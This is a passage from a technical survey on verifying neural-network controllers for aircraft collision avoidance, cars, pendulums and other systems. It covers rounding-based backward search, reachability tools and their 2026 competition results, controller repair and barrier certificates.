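The method first rounds the state before the network receives it, which changes the controller slightly. In the first attempt, Bak and Tran rounded positions to a grid of 500 ft, speeds to steps of 100 ft/s and headings to steps of 1.5 degrees. The rounded system has finitely many possible inputs, so a single run of the network determines its advisory for an entire cell of states. The method does not require analyzing the network's layers, and it works for a network of any size or type.

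They then divided the unsafe set into 1,267,200 cells and searched backward from each one:

1. Take the advisory that was in force when the aircraft entered the cell, and compute the set of states one second earlier. With a fixed turn rate the equations of motion are linear, so this takes one matrix multiplication.
2. Run each of the five networks that could have been active at that moment on every rounded state in the set. Keep the states in which the network really gives that advisory.
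3. Repeat from the states that remain. Stop when there are none left, or when one of them lies beyond 60,760 ft.

If no cell leads back to a possible start, the rounded system is safe. If one does, the search has found a path to a collision. Bak and Tran replay that path on the original, unrounded system. If the aircraft miss each other in the replay, Bak and Tran refine the grid and search again. They prove that this process ends with either a proof for the rounded system or a real counterexample.

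### The collisions

The search usually found a counterexample in less than a minute, and replaying the counterexamples in the original system also produced collisions. In one collision, the aircraft flies at 140 ft/s and an intruder approaches from the side at 1,113 ft/s. The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but 58 s after the start the two are only 309 ft apart because the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest that a larger operating range might solve this.

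In another case, the system causes the collision. An intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 ft/s, while the aircraft flies at 114 ft/s and has already cleared the intruder's path. On their initial courses, the two would pass more than 4,200 ft apart. The system orders a long right turn that takes the aircraft back into the intruder's path, and the two come within 254 ft of each other. Designers often judge these systems by comparing the number of near collisions in simulation with and without the system. A system can do well on this measure and still cause some collisions.

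In a third collision, the intruder flies at only 390 ft/s. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right, just as θ jumps from −π to π. Both values describe the same direction, directly behind the aircraft, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

Random simulation rarely found such collisions. When the aircraft started at the same altitude, 1.5 million encounters contained 17 collisions on average. When they started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, or about one collision in 21 million encounters. In 150 million runs with different starting altitudes, no collision occurred with the own aircraft flying faster than 343 ft/s, but the backward search found one at 964 ft/s.

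### A proof for fast aircraft

Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. With a finer grid (250 ft and 50 ft/s), the search covered 3.7 million cells in about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. It found no path from a possible starting state to a collision, which proves that the rounded system is safe at these speeds.

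The restriction could not be relaxed by much. For speeds between 950 and 1,000 ft/s the rounded system was unsafe, and further refinement led to the collision at 964 ft/s in the original system. The aircraft are 498.5 ft apart when they lose vertical separation, only 1.5 ft inside the limit.

The proof covers only the rounded controller, because the original networks could give a different advisory somewhere inside a cell. Engineers could make the proof apply to the controller in use by installing the rounding layer in the aircraft. Bak and Tran suggest that this might make certification easier, though usually with slightly worse performance.

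A second gap is that the analysis checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying at 1,200 ft/s each can approach each other at 2,400 ft/s. In a head-on encounter, the intruder would then cross the middle of the 1,000 ft wide NMAC zone in 0.42 s, so the analysis could miss a real NMAC and return "safe". Counterexamples are still valid, because each one identifies a moment when the aircraft are too close. Enlarging the zone, as with the wall in the previous section, would cover the time between checks, but it would add 1,200 ft to the radius, and a system that is safe for a radius of 500 ft may not be safe for 1,700 ft.

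Julian and Kochenderfer had earlier worked forward from the start of the encounter on HorizontalCAS, a simpler system modelled on ACAS Xu, and proved it safe for one fixed pair of speeds, 200 and 185 ft/s. Their method over-approximates the behaviour of the original networks instead of rounding their inputs, and can also allow for pilot delay and sensor error. Bak and Tran report that Julian and Kochenderfer's method took 227 processor-hours, while their own handled the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same speeds in 61 s, or about two processor-hours on their server. However, Bak and Tran's proof applies to networks with rounded inputs.

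### Deriving the network's property from the unsafe set

We learn little about collisions by verifying the ten ACAS Xu properties, because nobody derived them from the NMAC zone. But one can start from the zone, work out which advisories keep the aircraft out of it in each state, and require the network to choose one of those. This requirement is still an open-loop property, so a tool such as Reluplex can check it, but meeting it implies closed-loop safety.

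Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, did this for an early version of VerticalCAS, the system from the competition that advises climbs and descents. Here τ is the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. Suppose an aircraft in level flight receives the advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more, which is 25 ft/s, and τ is 10 s. The aircraft accelerates upward at a quarter of gravity until it reaches 25 ft/s, so after 10 s it has gained

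25 × 10 − 25² / (2 × 8.05) ≈ 211 ft.

If the intruder flies level, the advisory is safe as long as the intruder is no more than 111 ft above the aircraft's current altitude, because the aircraft will then pass at least 100 ft above the intruder.

This condition is too strict, since the system can change its advisory every second. If the intruder is 150 ft above the aircraft, a continued climb leads to an NMAC. But the system can reverse the advisory after one second and order a strong descent, which takes the aircraft about 320 ft below the intruder by the time they lose horizontal separation. Julian and colleagues call an advisory "safeable" if the aircraft can follow it for one second and still avoid the NMAC with a suitable next advisory. If the network always chooses a safeable advisory when there is one, an encounter that starts in a safeable state never becomes an NMAC, because each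 advisory leaves a safeable option for the next decision.

Reluplex accepts only linear constraints, so the researchers replaced the curved boundaries of these regions with straight segments and split the check into 42,032 queries. These took 11 hours and produced 3,957 counterexamples. Some revealed real faults, such as advising "clear of conflict" when a collision was imminent. Many others came from points where the region requiring a climb touches the region requiring a descent. The network would have to switch advisories exactly at these points, and a trained network is always slightly off. Julian and colleagues concluded that the requirement was too strict and proposed excluding a small area around such points.

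### From a control envelope to a polynomial condition

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) generalize this approach in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, with a method called VerSAILLE. It starts from a control envelope, a rule that specifies which actions are permitted in each state. The first step is to prove that every controller that obeys the envelope is safe. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that contain both control decisions and differential equations.

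A simplified version of their car-following example shows what such an envelope looks like. A car approaches another, which drives at constant speed. The gap between them is p metres and shrinks at w metres per second. The controller chooses an acceleration a once a second, and the car can brake at up to 5 m/s². It can still avoid a collision exactly when the gap exceeds the distance it needs to stop approaching:

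p > w² / 10.

An action is permitted if this inequality will still hold one second later. As long as the car is still approaching at the end of that second, this means

p − w − a/2 > (w + a)² / 10.

With a gap of 25 m and an approach speed of 10 m/s, the car may accelerate at up to 1.86 m/s². After one second at 2 m/s², the gap would be 14 m and the car would need 14.4 m to stop, so it would crash even under full braking.

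The first inequality is an invariant. If it holds at the start and every action is permitted, it holds after each second, so the proof has no time limit and doesn't require computing trajectories. The network must still be checked for any state that satisfies the first inequality but in which its output breaks the second. VerSAILLE derives this check automatically from the proved envelope. If no such state exists, the envelope's guarantee applies to the network for unlimited time.

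The second inequality contains the square of w + a, but most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Mosaic, the second part of the method, encloses each curved constraint between linear ones and divides the input space into regions, so that an existing verifier can answer a linear query in each. For the aircraft problem, a simple rewriting of the condition could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, while Mosaic produced about 19,000. Some of the counterexamples it finds are false alarms caused by the linear approximation. Because a ReLU network is piecewise linear, each counterexample lies in a region where the network is a single linear formula, and Mosaic removes the false alarms by using an exact solver to test the original polynomial condition there. Mosaic is therefore sound and complete, and it can list every region in which the network breaks the condition.

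### Results for VerticalCAS

Teuber and colleagues took a published control envelope for aircraft and applied the method to VerticalCAS networks, one for each previous advisory, each with six hidden layers of 45 units. They considered intruders in level flight up to 8,000 ft above or below the aircraft, with 6 to 40 s left until the loss of horizontal separation. As in earlier work, they ignored "clear of conflict" advisories.

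| Previous advisory | Verdict | Time (h) | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 | none |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 | none |
| Descend, 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb, 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent, 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb, 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent, 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
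| Strengthen climb, 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

In one counterexample, the aircraft has been told to climb, but the network reverses this to a strong descent, and a near mid-air collision (NMAC) follows 6 s later. The proof for "do not climb" needed the exact test because the linear approximation alone left false alarms. When the researchers let intruders climb or descend, they also found counterexamples for the two safe networks.

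The two positive verdicts do not make the complete system safe, even for level intruders. When one of these networks issues a new advisory, the network for that advisory makes the next decision, and the other six failed. Engineers can still use the lists of counterexample regions to retrain the networks or to decide where to switch to a backup controller.

Unlike Bak and Tran, Teuber and colleagues analyse the networks as they are. They criticise rounding because it yields a proof about a substitute system. Their method depends on a good envelope. If the envelope forbids harmless actions, a safe network can fail the test. Network size is another limit. The largest networks they verified had 270 ReLU units, slightly fewer than a single ACAS Xu network has.

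### The same networks with two different pilots

The 2026 competition used smaller VerticalCAS networks, with five hidden layers of 20 units. The verdict for an aircraft that starts with a vertical speed of −22.5 ft/s depends on how hard the pilot pulls up. The specification requires safety for every permitted choice of acceleration. Up to three choices at each of ten steps can give 59,049 sequences, so Sasaki and colleagues let the tools fix a strategy in which the pilot always takes either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder.

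A short calculation explains the results. Suppose the networks output a command to climb, or to stop descending, from the first second. The pilot may then pull up at between a quarter and a third of g. The table gives the competition verdicts and the smallest vertical gap at any step for an aircraft that starts 129 ft above the intruder, the closest start in the initial set.

| Initial vertical speed (ft/s) | Gap, weakest pull-up (ft) | Verdict, worst choice | Gap, middle pull-up (ft) | Verdict, middle choice | Gap, strongest pull-up (ft) |
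|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | 106.1 | Verified | 108.8 | Verified | 111.5 |
| −22.5 | 97.7 | Falsified | 102.8 | Verified | 105.5 |
| −25.5 | 88.7 | Falsified | 94.8 | Falsified | 99.5 |
| −28.5 | 79.4 | Falsified | 85.8 | Falsified | 91.8 |

The tools verified exactly the cases in which the gap stays above 100 ft. At −22.5 ft/s, the aircraft clears the limit by less than 3 ft with the middle choice. CROWN-Reach gave the same two verdicts as CORA at this speed, and JuliaReach, which ran only the middle choice, also verified it. Because the specification covers every choice, the system as specified is unsafe at this speed. At −25.5 ft/s, even the strongest pull-up is slightly too weak for the closest starts, so no controller could satisfy the formula for the whole initial set.

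The verified result for the worst choice at −19.5 ft/s is also limited, because the competition runs did not check every sequence of accelerations the pilot could choose. In that strategy, the pilot takes the worst acceleration at each step separately. The networks react to the aircraft's position and speed, so a different sequence might lead them to give a worse advisory later.

The networks are identical for both pilots. No open-loop property could therefore distinguish the verified case at −22.5 ft/s from the falsified one.

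## How does a verifier show that the unsafe set is never reached?

The tools that evaluated VerticalCAS apply reachability analysis to the network and the plant together. They over-approximate the reachable set one control step at a time and check whether each resulting set intersects U. Most of the difficulty is in keeping these sets small.

### One step by hand

For each control step, the tool does the following:

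1. Take the set that encloses the current states (at first, the initial set I).
2. Compute a set that encloses every output the network can produce on those states.
3. Push both sets through the plant equations to enclose the next states.
4. Test the result against U. If they do not overlap, repeat with the new set.

A system with one state variable and two neurons is small enough to work through by hand. Its plant and network are

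x′ = x + u,  u = −relu(x) + relu(−x),

where x′ is the next state and relu(z) is the larger of z and 0. The state starts in [−1, 1], and U contains all x ≥ 1.5. The network's formula is a roundabout way of writing −x. At x = 0.7, for example, the first neuron outputs 0.7 and the second outputs 0, so u = −0.7 and the next state is 0. Every start leads to 0, so the system is safe.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range. Both relu(x) and relu(−x) lie in [0, 1], so u lies in [−1, 1] and x + u lies in [−2, 2]. This range overlaps U, although no trajectory goes near U. Reaching 2 would require x = 1 and u = 1, but the network outputs −1 at x = 1. The range is too wide because the interval for u doesn't record which x produced each output.

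Splitting the initial set at 0 removes the false alarm. For states in [0, 1], the second neuron outputs 0, so u lies in [−1, 0] and the next state lies in [−1, 1]. For states in [−1, 0], the first neuron outputs 0, so u lies in [0, 1] and the next state again lies in [−1, 1]. Neither result overlaps U, so two interval calculations prove the system safe.

A better method keeps the relation between x and u. On [0, 1] the network is exactly u = −x, so x + u is exactly 0, and the same holds on [−1, 0]. Without the split, neither neuron is linear over the whole range, so the tool encloses each one between two straight lines:

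x/2 ≤ relu(x) ≤ x/2 + 1/2,  −x/2 ≤ relu(−x) ≤ −x/2 + 1/2.

Together these give −x − 1/2 ≤ u ≤ −x + 1/2. When the tool adds x, the x terms cancel and leave [−0.5, 0.5].

| Method | Enclosure of the next state | Proves safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [−2, 2] | No |
| Intervals, start split at 0 | [−1, 1] from each half | Yes |
| Linear bounds | [−0.5, 0.5] | Yes |
| Linear bounds, start split at 0 | exactly 0 | Yes |

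Over ten steps, interval arithmetic without splitting grows an enclosure of ±1 to ±1,024, because it doubles the enclosure at every step. Linear bounds halve it at every step, which shrinks it to about ±0.001.

### Other sources of excess

The shape of the enclosure also matters. If a unit square turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has sides 1.41 times as long and twice the area. If a tool draws a new upright box around the previous one after every eighth of a turn, then after a full turn the box's sides are 16 times too long, although the true square is back where it began. This growth is called the wrapping effect. CLIPPER, the branch-and-bound tool introduced earlier, reports its sets as upright boxes. Akinwande and colleagues think wrapping is probably why CLIPPER was less precise than CORA on a steered car and the navigating robot, whose motion turns the set.

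For a plant in continuous time, the tool must also enclose the states between network updates. A common method starts from a candidate box and checks that the motion cannot leave it during the step. The robot starts at rest and accelerates at no more than 1, so in the first 0.2 s its speed stays between −0.2 and 0.2. Its x coordinate can then change by at most 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so x stays between 2.86 and 3.14 throughout the step. The tool uses this rough box to bound the error of a more precise formula, a Taylor expansion in time, which lowers the bound on the change in x to about 0.02.

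### What each kind of tool keeps and loses

A Taylor model represents the current state as a polynomial in the starting values, plus an interval that bounds all errors. It suits the plant because solutions of smooth equations of motion are close to polynomials over a short time. However, no polynomial reproduces the kink of a ReLU at zero, so each network execution widens the error interval, and the tool loses track of how the errors in that interval are related. High-dimensional systems also need long polynomials. A general cubic polynomial has 35 terms with four variables and 455 with twelve.

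JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach therefore use Taylor models for the plant and another method for the network. JuliaReach encloses the network's outputs in a zonotope, which is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. Linear operations on a zonotope are exact because they only transform the centre and the vectors. A ReLU whose input could have either sign adds a new factor to cover the approximation error. In the example above, a zonotope gives the same interval, [−0.5, 0.5], as linear bounds.

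CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products of the factors and can therefore represent curved sets. The number of terms grows with every operation, so the tool occasionally has to merge small terms, which enlarges the set. Akinwande and colleagues found that CORA failed on two of the larger discrete-time benchmarks that CLIPPER solved. They blame CORA's representation, which requires more computation as the number of state variables and the size of the network grow.

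Star sets, the main representation in NNV, have a centre and vectors, as zonotopes do, but any linear inequalities may restrict the factors that multiply the vectors. This allows exact analysis of a ReLU network. Wherever a neuron's input could have either sign, the tool splits the star in two and continues with both parts. Fifty such neurons could produce up to 2⁵⁰ stars, so tools often keep a single star and enclose the ReLU with extra inequalities. A nonlinear plant generally doesn't turn a star into another star, so that part of the loop needs a further approximation.

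Mixed-integer encodings turn the entire problem into an optimisation with some variables restricted to 0 or 1. If a neuron's input z lies between l < 0 and m > 0, then its output y = relu(z) satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ m·b, y ≤ z − l·(1 − b), with b equal to 0 or 1.

These conditions force y = z when b = 1 and y = 0 when b = 0. For the small example, a solver would find that the largest possible next state is 0, without anyone choosing where to split. The encoding represents a ReLU network exactly, but it replaces the curves in the plant equations with piecewise-linear bounds, and the solving time can grow exponentially with the number of 0-or-1 variables. On the steered car, whose network has 500 neurons, two tools of this kind took 3,941 s and 16,348 s, while CLIPPER took 79 s. The encoding does not work for networks with smooth activations such as sigmoid.

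Linear bound propagation encloses each neuron's output between two lines. The tool substitutes these bounds backward through the layers until it has linear lower and upper bounds on each network output in terms of the inputs. Graphics processors can do this for many pieces of the input set in parallel, which lets the method handle large networks. However, because the method encloses each neuron separately, the bounds get looser from layer to layer. Branch-and-bound tightens them by splitting the input set or by treating the positive and negative cases of a neuron separately.

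CLIPPER extends this method from the network to the whole loop. It treats all the steps up to the horizon as one computation that alternates between network and plant, and it bounds each nonlinear term of the plant above and below by linear functions. It can then propagate linear bounds from the last step back to the initial state. Because this takes a lot of computation, CLIPPER first computes a separate box for each step, which loses the relations between steps. It links the steps only where the boxes are too large to complete the proof.

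immrax, the fourth tool in the competition, can treat the lower and upper corners of a box as the state of a system with twice as many variables. A single simulation of the larger system then encloses every trajectory of the original. This is fast but, as with other boxes, it can lose relations between variables. The tool also has a newer method that tracks general polytopes in a similar way.

### Working from both ends

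A forward analysis of the robot has to control the excess over 30 steps. If the excess grew by 10 percent per step, it would be about four times as large after 15 steps and about 17 times as large after 30. Akinwande and colleagues therefore propose FaBRe, which works forward from the initial set for part of the horizon and backward from the goal or unsafe set for the rest.

To prove that the machine avoids U, the tool over-approximates two sets: the states the machine can be in after the forward part, and the states from which it could enter U in the remaining steps. If these sets do not overlap, the machine cannot enter U in the remaining steps. The forward sets must also not overlap U, which rules out entry during the forward part.

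To prove that the machine reaches its goal, the tool needs an under-approximation of the backward set, in which every state is certain to lead to the goal. If this set contains the entire forward set, every trajectory reaches the goal. An over-approximation would not be enough, because it might contain states that never reach the goal.

Computing backward through a network is hard because many different inputs can give the same output. FaBRe computes its over-approximation by solving an optimisation problem for the smallest and largest value of each state variable that could lead into the target in one step. For the under-approximation, one method shrinks the resulting box around its centre and searches for the largest version whose forward image lies inside the target. Another samples points in the box, keeps those that land in the target, and tests the box around them. The proposal gives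 no experimental results, so it does not show whether computing both forward and backward is faster in practice.

### A limit on all methods

No tool can succeed on every system, whatever set representation it uses. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every ReLU controller, whether the system ever reaches a given set. This is true even if the plant's next state is just the network's output.

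The proof turns a simple computer program into a network. The program has two counters that hold whole numbers, and its instructions can add one to a counter, subtract one unless the counter is already 0, or jump to another line if a counter is 0. Programs of this kind can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can decide for all of them whether they eventually stop. The system's state consists of the current line number p and the two counters, and each execution of the network carries out one instruction. To select the right instruction, the network needs a signal that is 1 when p equals a certain line number ℓ and 0 on every other line. ReLUs can compute this as

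relu(relu(p − ℓ + 1) − 2·relu(p − ℓ)).

The system reaches the set of states in which p is the stop line if and only if the program stops. No verifier can settle every such question, because it could then decide which programs stop, which is impossible. The construction needs only three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers, whole-number weights and a single initial state.

The result depends on the number of steps being unlimited. A ReLU network maps a polytope to a finite union of polytopes, and so does a linear plant. Over a finite horizon of, say, 30 steps, the exact reachable set is therefore also a finite union, though perhaps an enormous one, and a computer can check whether it intersects U. Schilling and Zimmermann show that for a broad class of plants one can check one step, then two, and so on. This search eventually finds any reachable violation, but it never terminates on a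 safe system.

Such exact computation is usually not available for plants whose equations contain sines and products of variables. Tools for these plants use over-approximation and a fixed number of steps, so they can always finish, but they sometimes return "unknown".

### Results of the 2026 competition

In the 2026 competition, four tools ran on the same server and attempted 12 benchmarks, some with several instances. CORA verified 14 instances (one on a reduced initial set), falsified 7 and returned "unknown" on 2. CROWN-Reach verified 14, falsified 7 and returned "unknown" on 1, while JuliaReach verified 11, falsified 4 and returned "unknown" on 2.

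The table gives the results for all benchmarks except VerticalCAS. Each entry gives the result (V for verified, F for falsified or ? for unknown), followed by the time in seconds. A dash means no entry. "3 × 64" means three hidden layers of 64 neurons.

| Instance | State variables | Hidden layers | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | V 3.2 | V 2.9 | V 0.5 |
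| Cart on a spring, stay in a box | 4 | 3 × 100 | V 9.0 | V 2.9 | V 65.6 |
| Cart on a spring, reach a goal (sigmoid) | 4 | 3 × 20 | V 4.7 | V 7.1 | V 0.1 |
| Cart on a spring, reach a goal (tanh) | 4 | 3 × 20 | V 2.4 | V 5.9 | V 0.1 |
| Steered car | 4 | 1 × 500 | V 8.0 | V 10.5 | V 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2 × 25 | V 4.1 | V 0.6 | V 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, less robust network | 4 | – | ? 5.6 | V 67.3 | V 824.7 |
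| Double pendulum, more robust network | 4 | – | F 5.6 | F 1.2 | F 0.4 |
| Airplane | 12 | 100, 100, 20 | F 6.8 | F 6.1 | F 1.9 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | V 5.2 | V 3.2 | V 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | V 33.4 | V 3,465.8 | ? 9.5 |
| Docking spacecraft | 4 | 2 × 256 | ? 95.0 | – | ? 7.5 |
| Robot, standard network | 4 | 2 × 64 | V 411.6 | V 134.9 | – |
| Robot, robust network | 4 | 2 × 64 | V 2.3 | V 22.5 | V 7.6 |
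| Pole on a cart | 4 | – | V 227.2 (reduced set) | ? 6.5 | – |

Sasaki and colleagues note that none of these networks has more than a thousand neurons, while verifiers can handle much larger networks when they analyse a network alone. In a closed loop, however, the tool has to enclose the network's outputs again at every step. The network that balances the pole acts every 0.02 s, or 500 times in the 10 s of the specification, and Sasaki and colleagues suspect that most tools fail here because of this high frequency.

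The verdict can depend heavily on the method. CORA verified the quadrotor in about half a minute, while CROWN-Reach divided the initial set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove the property only after its developers narrowed six of the initial set's ranges from ±0.4 to ±0.004, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume.

immrax listed results for six instances, but it assumes that the network updates its output continuously instead of at fixed intervals. This changes the system as well as the method. The single pendulum, which the other three tools verified, violates its specification under continuous feedback. For attitude control, the results table lists immrax's verdict as "falsified", but the accompanying text describes a successful verification.

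The 2025 competition used the same benchmarks and hardware, and the returning tools reached essentially the same verdicts. The most notable change in 2026 was speed, with JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum, for example, falling from 40 minutes to 14.

### The same benchmarks in discrete time

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on discrete-time versions of 12 instances, leaving out the double pendulum, the pole on a cart and VerticalCAS. They count ten as solved. CLIPPER certified the specification in six of these and computed the reachable sets in the other four, where the specification does not hold. It failed on the quadrotor and the docking spacecraft, as did every other tool they tried. CORA solved eight instances, immrax seven, and CROWN-Reach and the two mixed-integer tools four each.

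The comparison with CROWN-Reach is less informative than it appears, because the tool has no discrete-time mode and the researchers had to replace part of its code. The modified version failed on cruise control, the steered car and both robot networks, all of which the original had verified in continuous time. CORA and CROWN-Reach had also verified the quadrotor in continuous time, so the docking spacecraft is the only system that no tool has verified in either setting. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the spacecraft's curved speed limit.

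### Why three true specifications become false

Of the four specifications that fail in discrete time, only the airplane's also fails in continuous time. All three tools that analysed the original feedback loop verified the others, which are the two goal specifications for the cart on a spring and the one for the single pendulum. Akinwande and colleagues do not explain the difference, but a short calculation shows what happens to the cart.

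The discrete versions use Euler's method, which the competition prescribes. It computes the rates of change at the start of a step and assumes that they stay constant until the end. For the cart's position p and velocity q, with a step of 0.5 s and ignoring the controller's small push, this gives

p′ = p + 0.5q,  q′ = q − 0.5p.

A real cart on a frictionless spring oscillates with constant amplitude. In the discrete version, p² + q² grows by a factor of 1.25 at every step, so the amplitude grows by a factor of 1.118 per step and 3.05 over ten steps. Starting from the middle of the initial set, (−0.76, −0.44), and without any push, the real cart would reach (0.21, −0.85) after 5 s, while the discrete cart would reach (1.51, −2.21). The real cart would end just outside the goal, which requires p between −0.1 and 0.2 and q between −0.9 and −0.6, so a slight push would be enough to bring it inside.

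No controller could correct this, because the push changes q by at most 0.05 per step. The discrete cart isn't in the goal at the start or after the first step, and from the second step on it is always too far from the origin to be there. The specification is therefore false for every network. Ten smaller Euler steps between control updates would reduce the growth over 5 s from 205 percent to about 13 percent.

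For the pendulum, the explanation is less certain. Its angle may start at 1.175 rad and be rising at 0.2 rad/s, and it must be at most 1 rad after 0.5 s. Meeting this limit with constant acceleration requires 2.2 rad/s² towards the permitted range. Euler's method uses the speed from the start of each step, so the angle falls too slowly. With the same acceleration, it is still 1.0275 rad after ten steps of 0.05 s. A controller that barely meets the deadline in continuous time would therefore miss it in discrete time. The network's margin appears to be small, because the pendulum also arrives too late in immrax's simulation with continuous feedback.

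The same kind of calculation casts doubt on one of CLIPPER's six certificates. The third specification for the cart requires its position to stay between −2 and 2, and the published step is 1 s. From the middle of the initial set, (0.65, −0.65), the Euler positions are 0, −1.3 and −2.6, again ignoring the push. Even with the most favourable start and push, the cart's position is below −2.3 at the third step, so the specification cannot hold. Yet Akinwande and colleagues list it as certified by CLIPPER and four other tools. Either the runs used a shorter step than the published one or the entry is wrong.

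### Refining a failed proof

If an enclosure overlaps U and the tool finds no counterexample, the tool can tighten the enclosure. The simplest way is to split the initial set into smaller pieces. This takes much more computation as the number of state variables grows, because halving each variable's range once gives 16 pieces with four variables and 4,096 with twelve.

CLIPPER can also split the set of states at an intermediate step. Akinwande and colleagues compared this with splitting only the initial set, using 96 pieces in both cases. On the steered car and attitude control, intermediate splits made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller and took 15 to 25 percent longer.

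CLIPPER chooses each split by estimating how much it will tighten the result. It could also split individual neurons into cases, but it never did on these benchmarks. In the first pass over the steered car, only seven neurons had inputs that could be either positive or negative. The other neurons behaved linearly, so most of the excess came from the plant. A better network verifier would therefore improve this proof little.

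### Training a network that is easier to verify

CORA verified the robot's robust network about 180 times faster than the standard one, and the two differ only in their training. Developers trained the robust network by replacing each training state with a small set of states around it and adjusting the weights based on the network's behaviour across the whole set. This discourages sharp output changes between neighbouring states, which probably explains why the enclosures stay tighter.

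The robust network was also easier to verify with the other tools. CROWN-Reach had to split the initial set into 640 pieces for the standard network and 25 for the robust one. JuliaReach could verify only the robust network. In discrete time, CLIPPER took 865 s for the standard network and 106 s for the robust one.

Robust training doesn't guarantee that a network meets its specification. For the double pendulum, all three tools in the table falsified the more robust network's specification, while two verified the less robust network's. The more robust network had to satisfy tighter limits, so this is not a fair comparison of the two networks.

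### Repairing the controller

If the violation is real, no refinement will produce a proof, and the engineer has to change the controller. Retraining on the counterexamples may introduce new failures elsewhere. Forbidding the last action before the collision may not prevent it, since a car already travelling too fast will hit the obstacle even under full braking.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, use the failed reachability analysis to find an earlier point at which to intervene. Their method, ReachECO, applies to controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and use one fixed action in each. It doesn't work on ordinary ReLU networks, whose output can vary within a cell. The repair proceeds as follows:

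1. Compute the reachable sets forward until some set cannot take its next step safely.
2. Search for other actions that would keep the machine safe from there.
3. If there are none, go back one step and search for actions that keep it safe for one step longer. Continue backward until a safe continuation exists.
4. Choose one action for each cell so that all the safe continuations found so far remain possible, and stay close to the original controller.
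5. Repeat the forward analysis from the earliest step that the change affects.

The fourth operation is necessary because two repairs may require different actions in the same cell. A constraint solver then searches for a compatible choice, and if there is none, the search goes back further. Kresse and colleagues prove that the method terminates and that any controller it returns is safe up to the stated horizon. They also prove that an exhaustive version finds a repair whenever one exists that the reachability tool could verify.

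The researchers tested ReachECO on five controllers for a car that follows another at constant speed. Given only the definition of a collision, and with full braking as the only alternative action, it repaired and verified all five in 19 s on average. It changed about 13 percent of the cells, mostly close to the inevitable collision set, the states from which no control input can prevent a crash. For comparison, they retrained conventional networks with another method that was also given only the definition of a collision. None of those controllers avoided every collision, even in simulation.

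Knowing the inevitable collision set in advance makes repair faster. On a smaller version of the problem, ReachECO took 163 s without information about this set, 29 s when it learned parts of the set during the search, and 3 s when given the exact set. With the exact set, retraining combined with an existing verifier also produced safe controllers for the full problem, but it took 25 s and changed 97 percent of the cells, compared with 2 s and 8 percent for ReachECO.

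The method also repaired and certified three controllers for a docking spacecraft. For the controller with the most unsafe steps in simulation, ReachECO changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. None of the three is the competition's network, so that benchmark remains unsolved.

In the last test, a controller for a small car had no collisions in 1,000 simulated runs, but the reachability analysis found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 s and obtained a proof. The simulated runs almost never visited several of these cells. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the repair had removed rare collisions or had changed harmless actions that looked dangerous only because of the over-approximation.

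## Can safety be proved for all time, without following every trajectory?

The reachability proofs in the previous section cover only a finite horizon, and extending the robot's proof from 6 s to an hour would take 18,000 control steps. In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020) give the limited horizon and the growing error as reasons to use a barrier certificate instead, which is a function of the state whose zero level separates the initial set from the unsafe set. If no trajectory can cross that level towards the unsafe side, the system is safe for all time, and there is no need to compute its trajectories.

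### A car that can no longer stop

A car drives straight at a wall. Its speed is v, its distance from the wall is d, and it can brake at up to a = 5 m/s². The unsafe set is U = {d < 0}. Suppose the controller acts every 0.2 s and follows the rule that the next step must not end in U. At 10 m/s the car covers 2 m per step, so the rule lets it continue at full speed until it is 2 m from the wall. Even with full braking from there, it hits the wall at 8.9 m/s.

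To stop, the car needs v/a seconds, during which it travels v²/(2a) metres. The inevitable collision set is therefore

{d < v²/(2a)}.

At 10 m/s, this set contains every state less than 10 m from the wall, and at 20 m/s, every state less than 40 m away. A car that is 9 m away at 10 m/s is still well outside U, but no controller can prevent the collision. The control envelope in the car-following example used the same formula, with the approach speed in place of v.

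A safety proof therefore has to keep the car out of this larger set. Let

B = v²/(2a) − d.

This is the distance by which the car would overshoot the wall under full braking. It is positive in the inevitable collision set and at most 0 everywhere else. Under full braking, v falls at the rate a and d falls at the rate v, so

dB/dt = (v/a) × (−a) + v = 0.

B keeps its starting value until the car stands still, so we can tell where the car will stop without simulating the braking. For example, a car that starts with B = −3 stops 3 m before the wall.

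### Three conditions on one function

Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced barrier certificates in 2004, for systems that combine continuous motion with switching. Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, use a strict version with three conditions:
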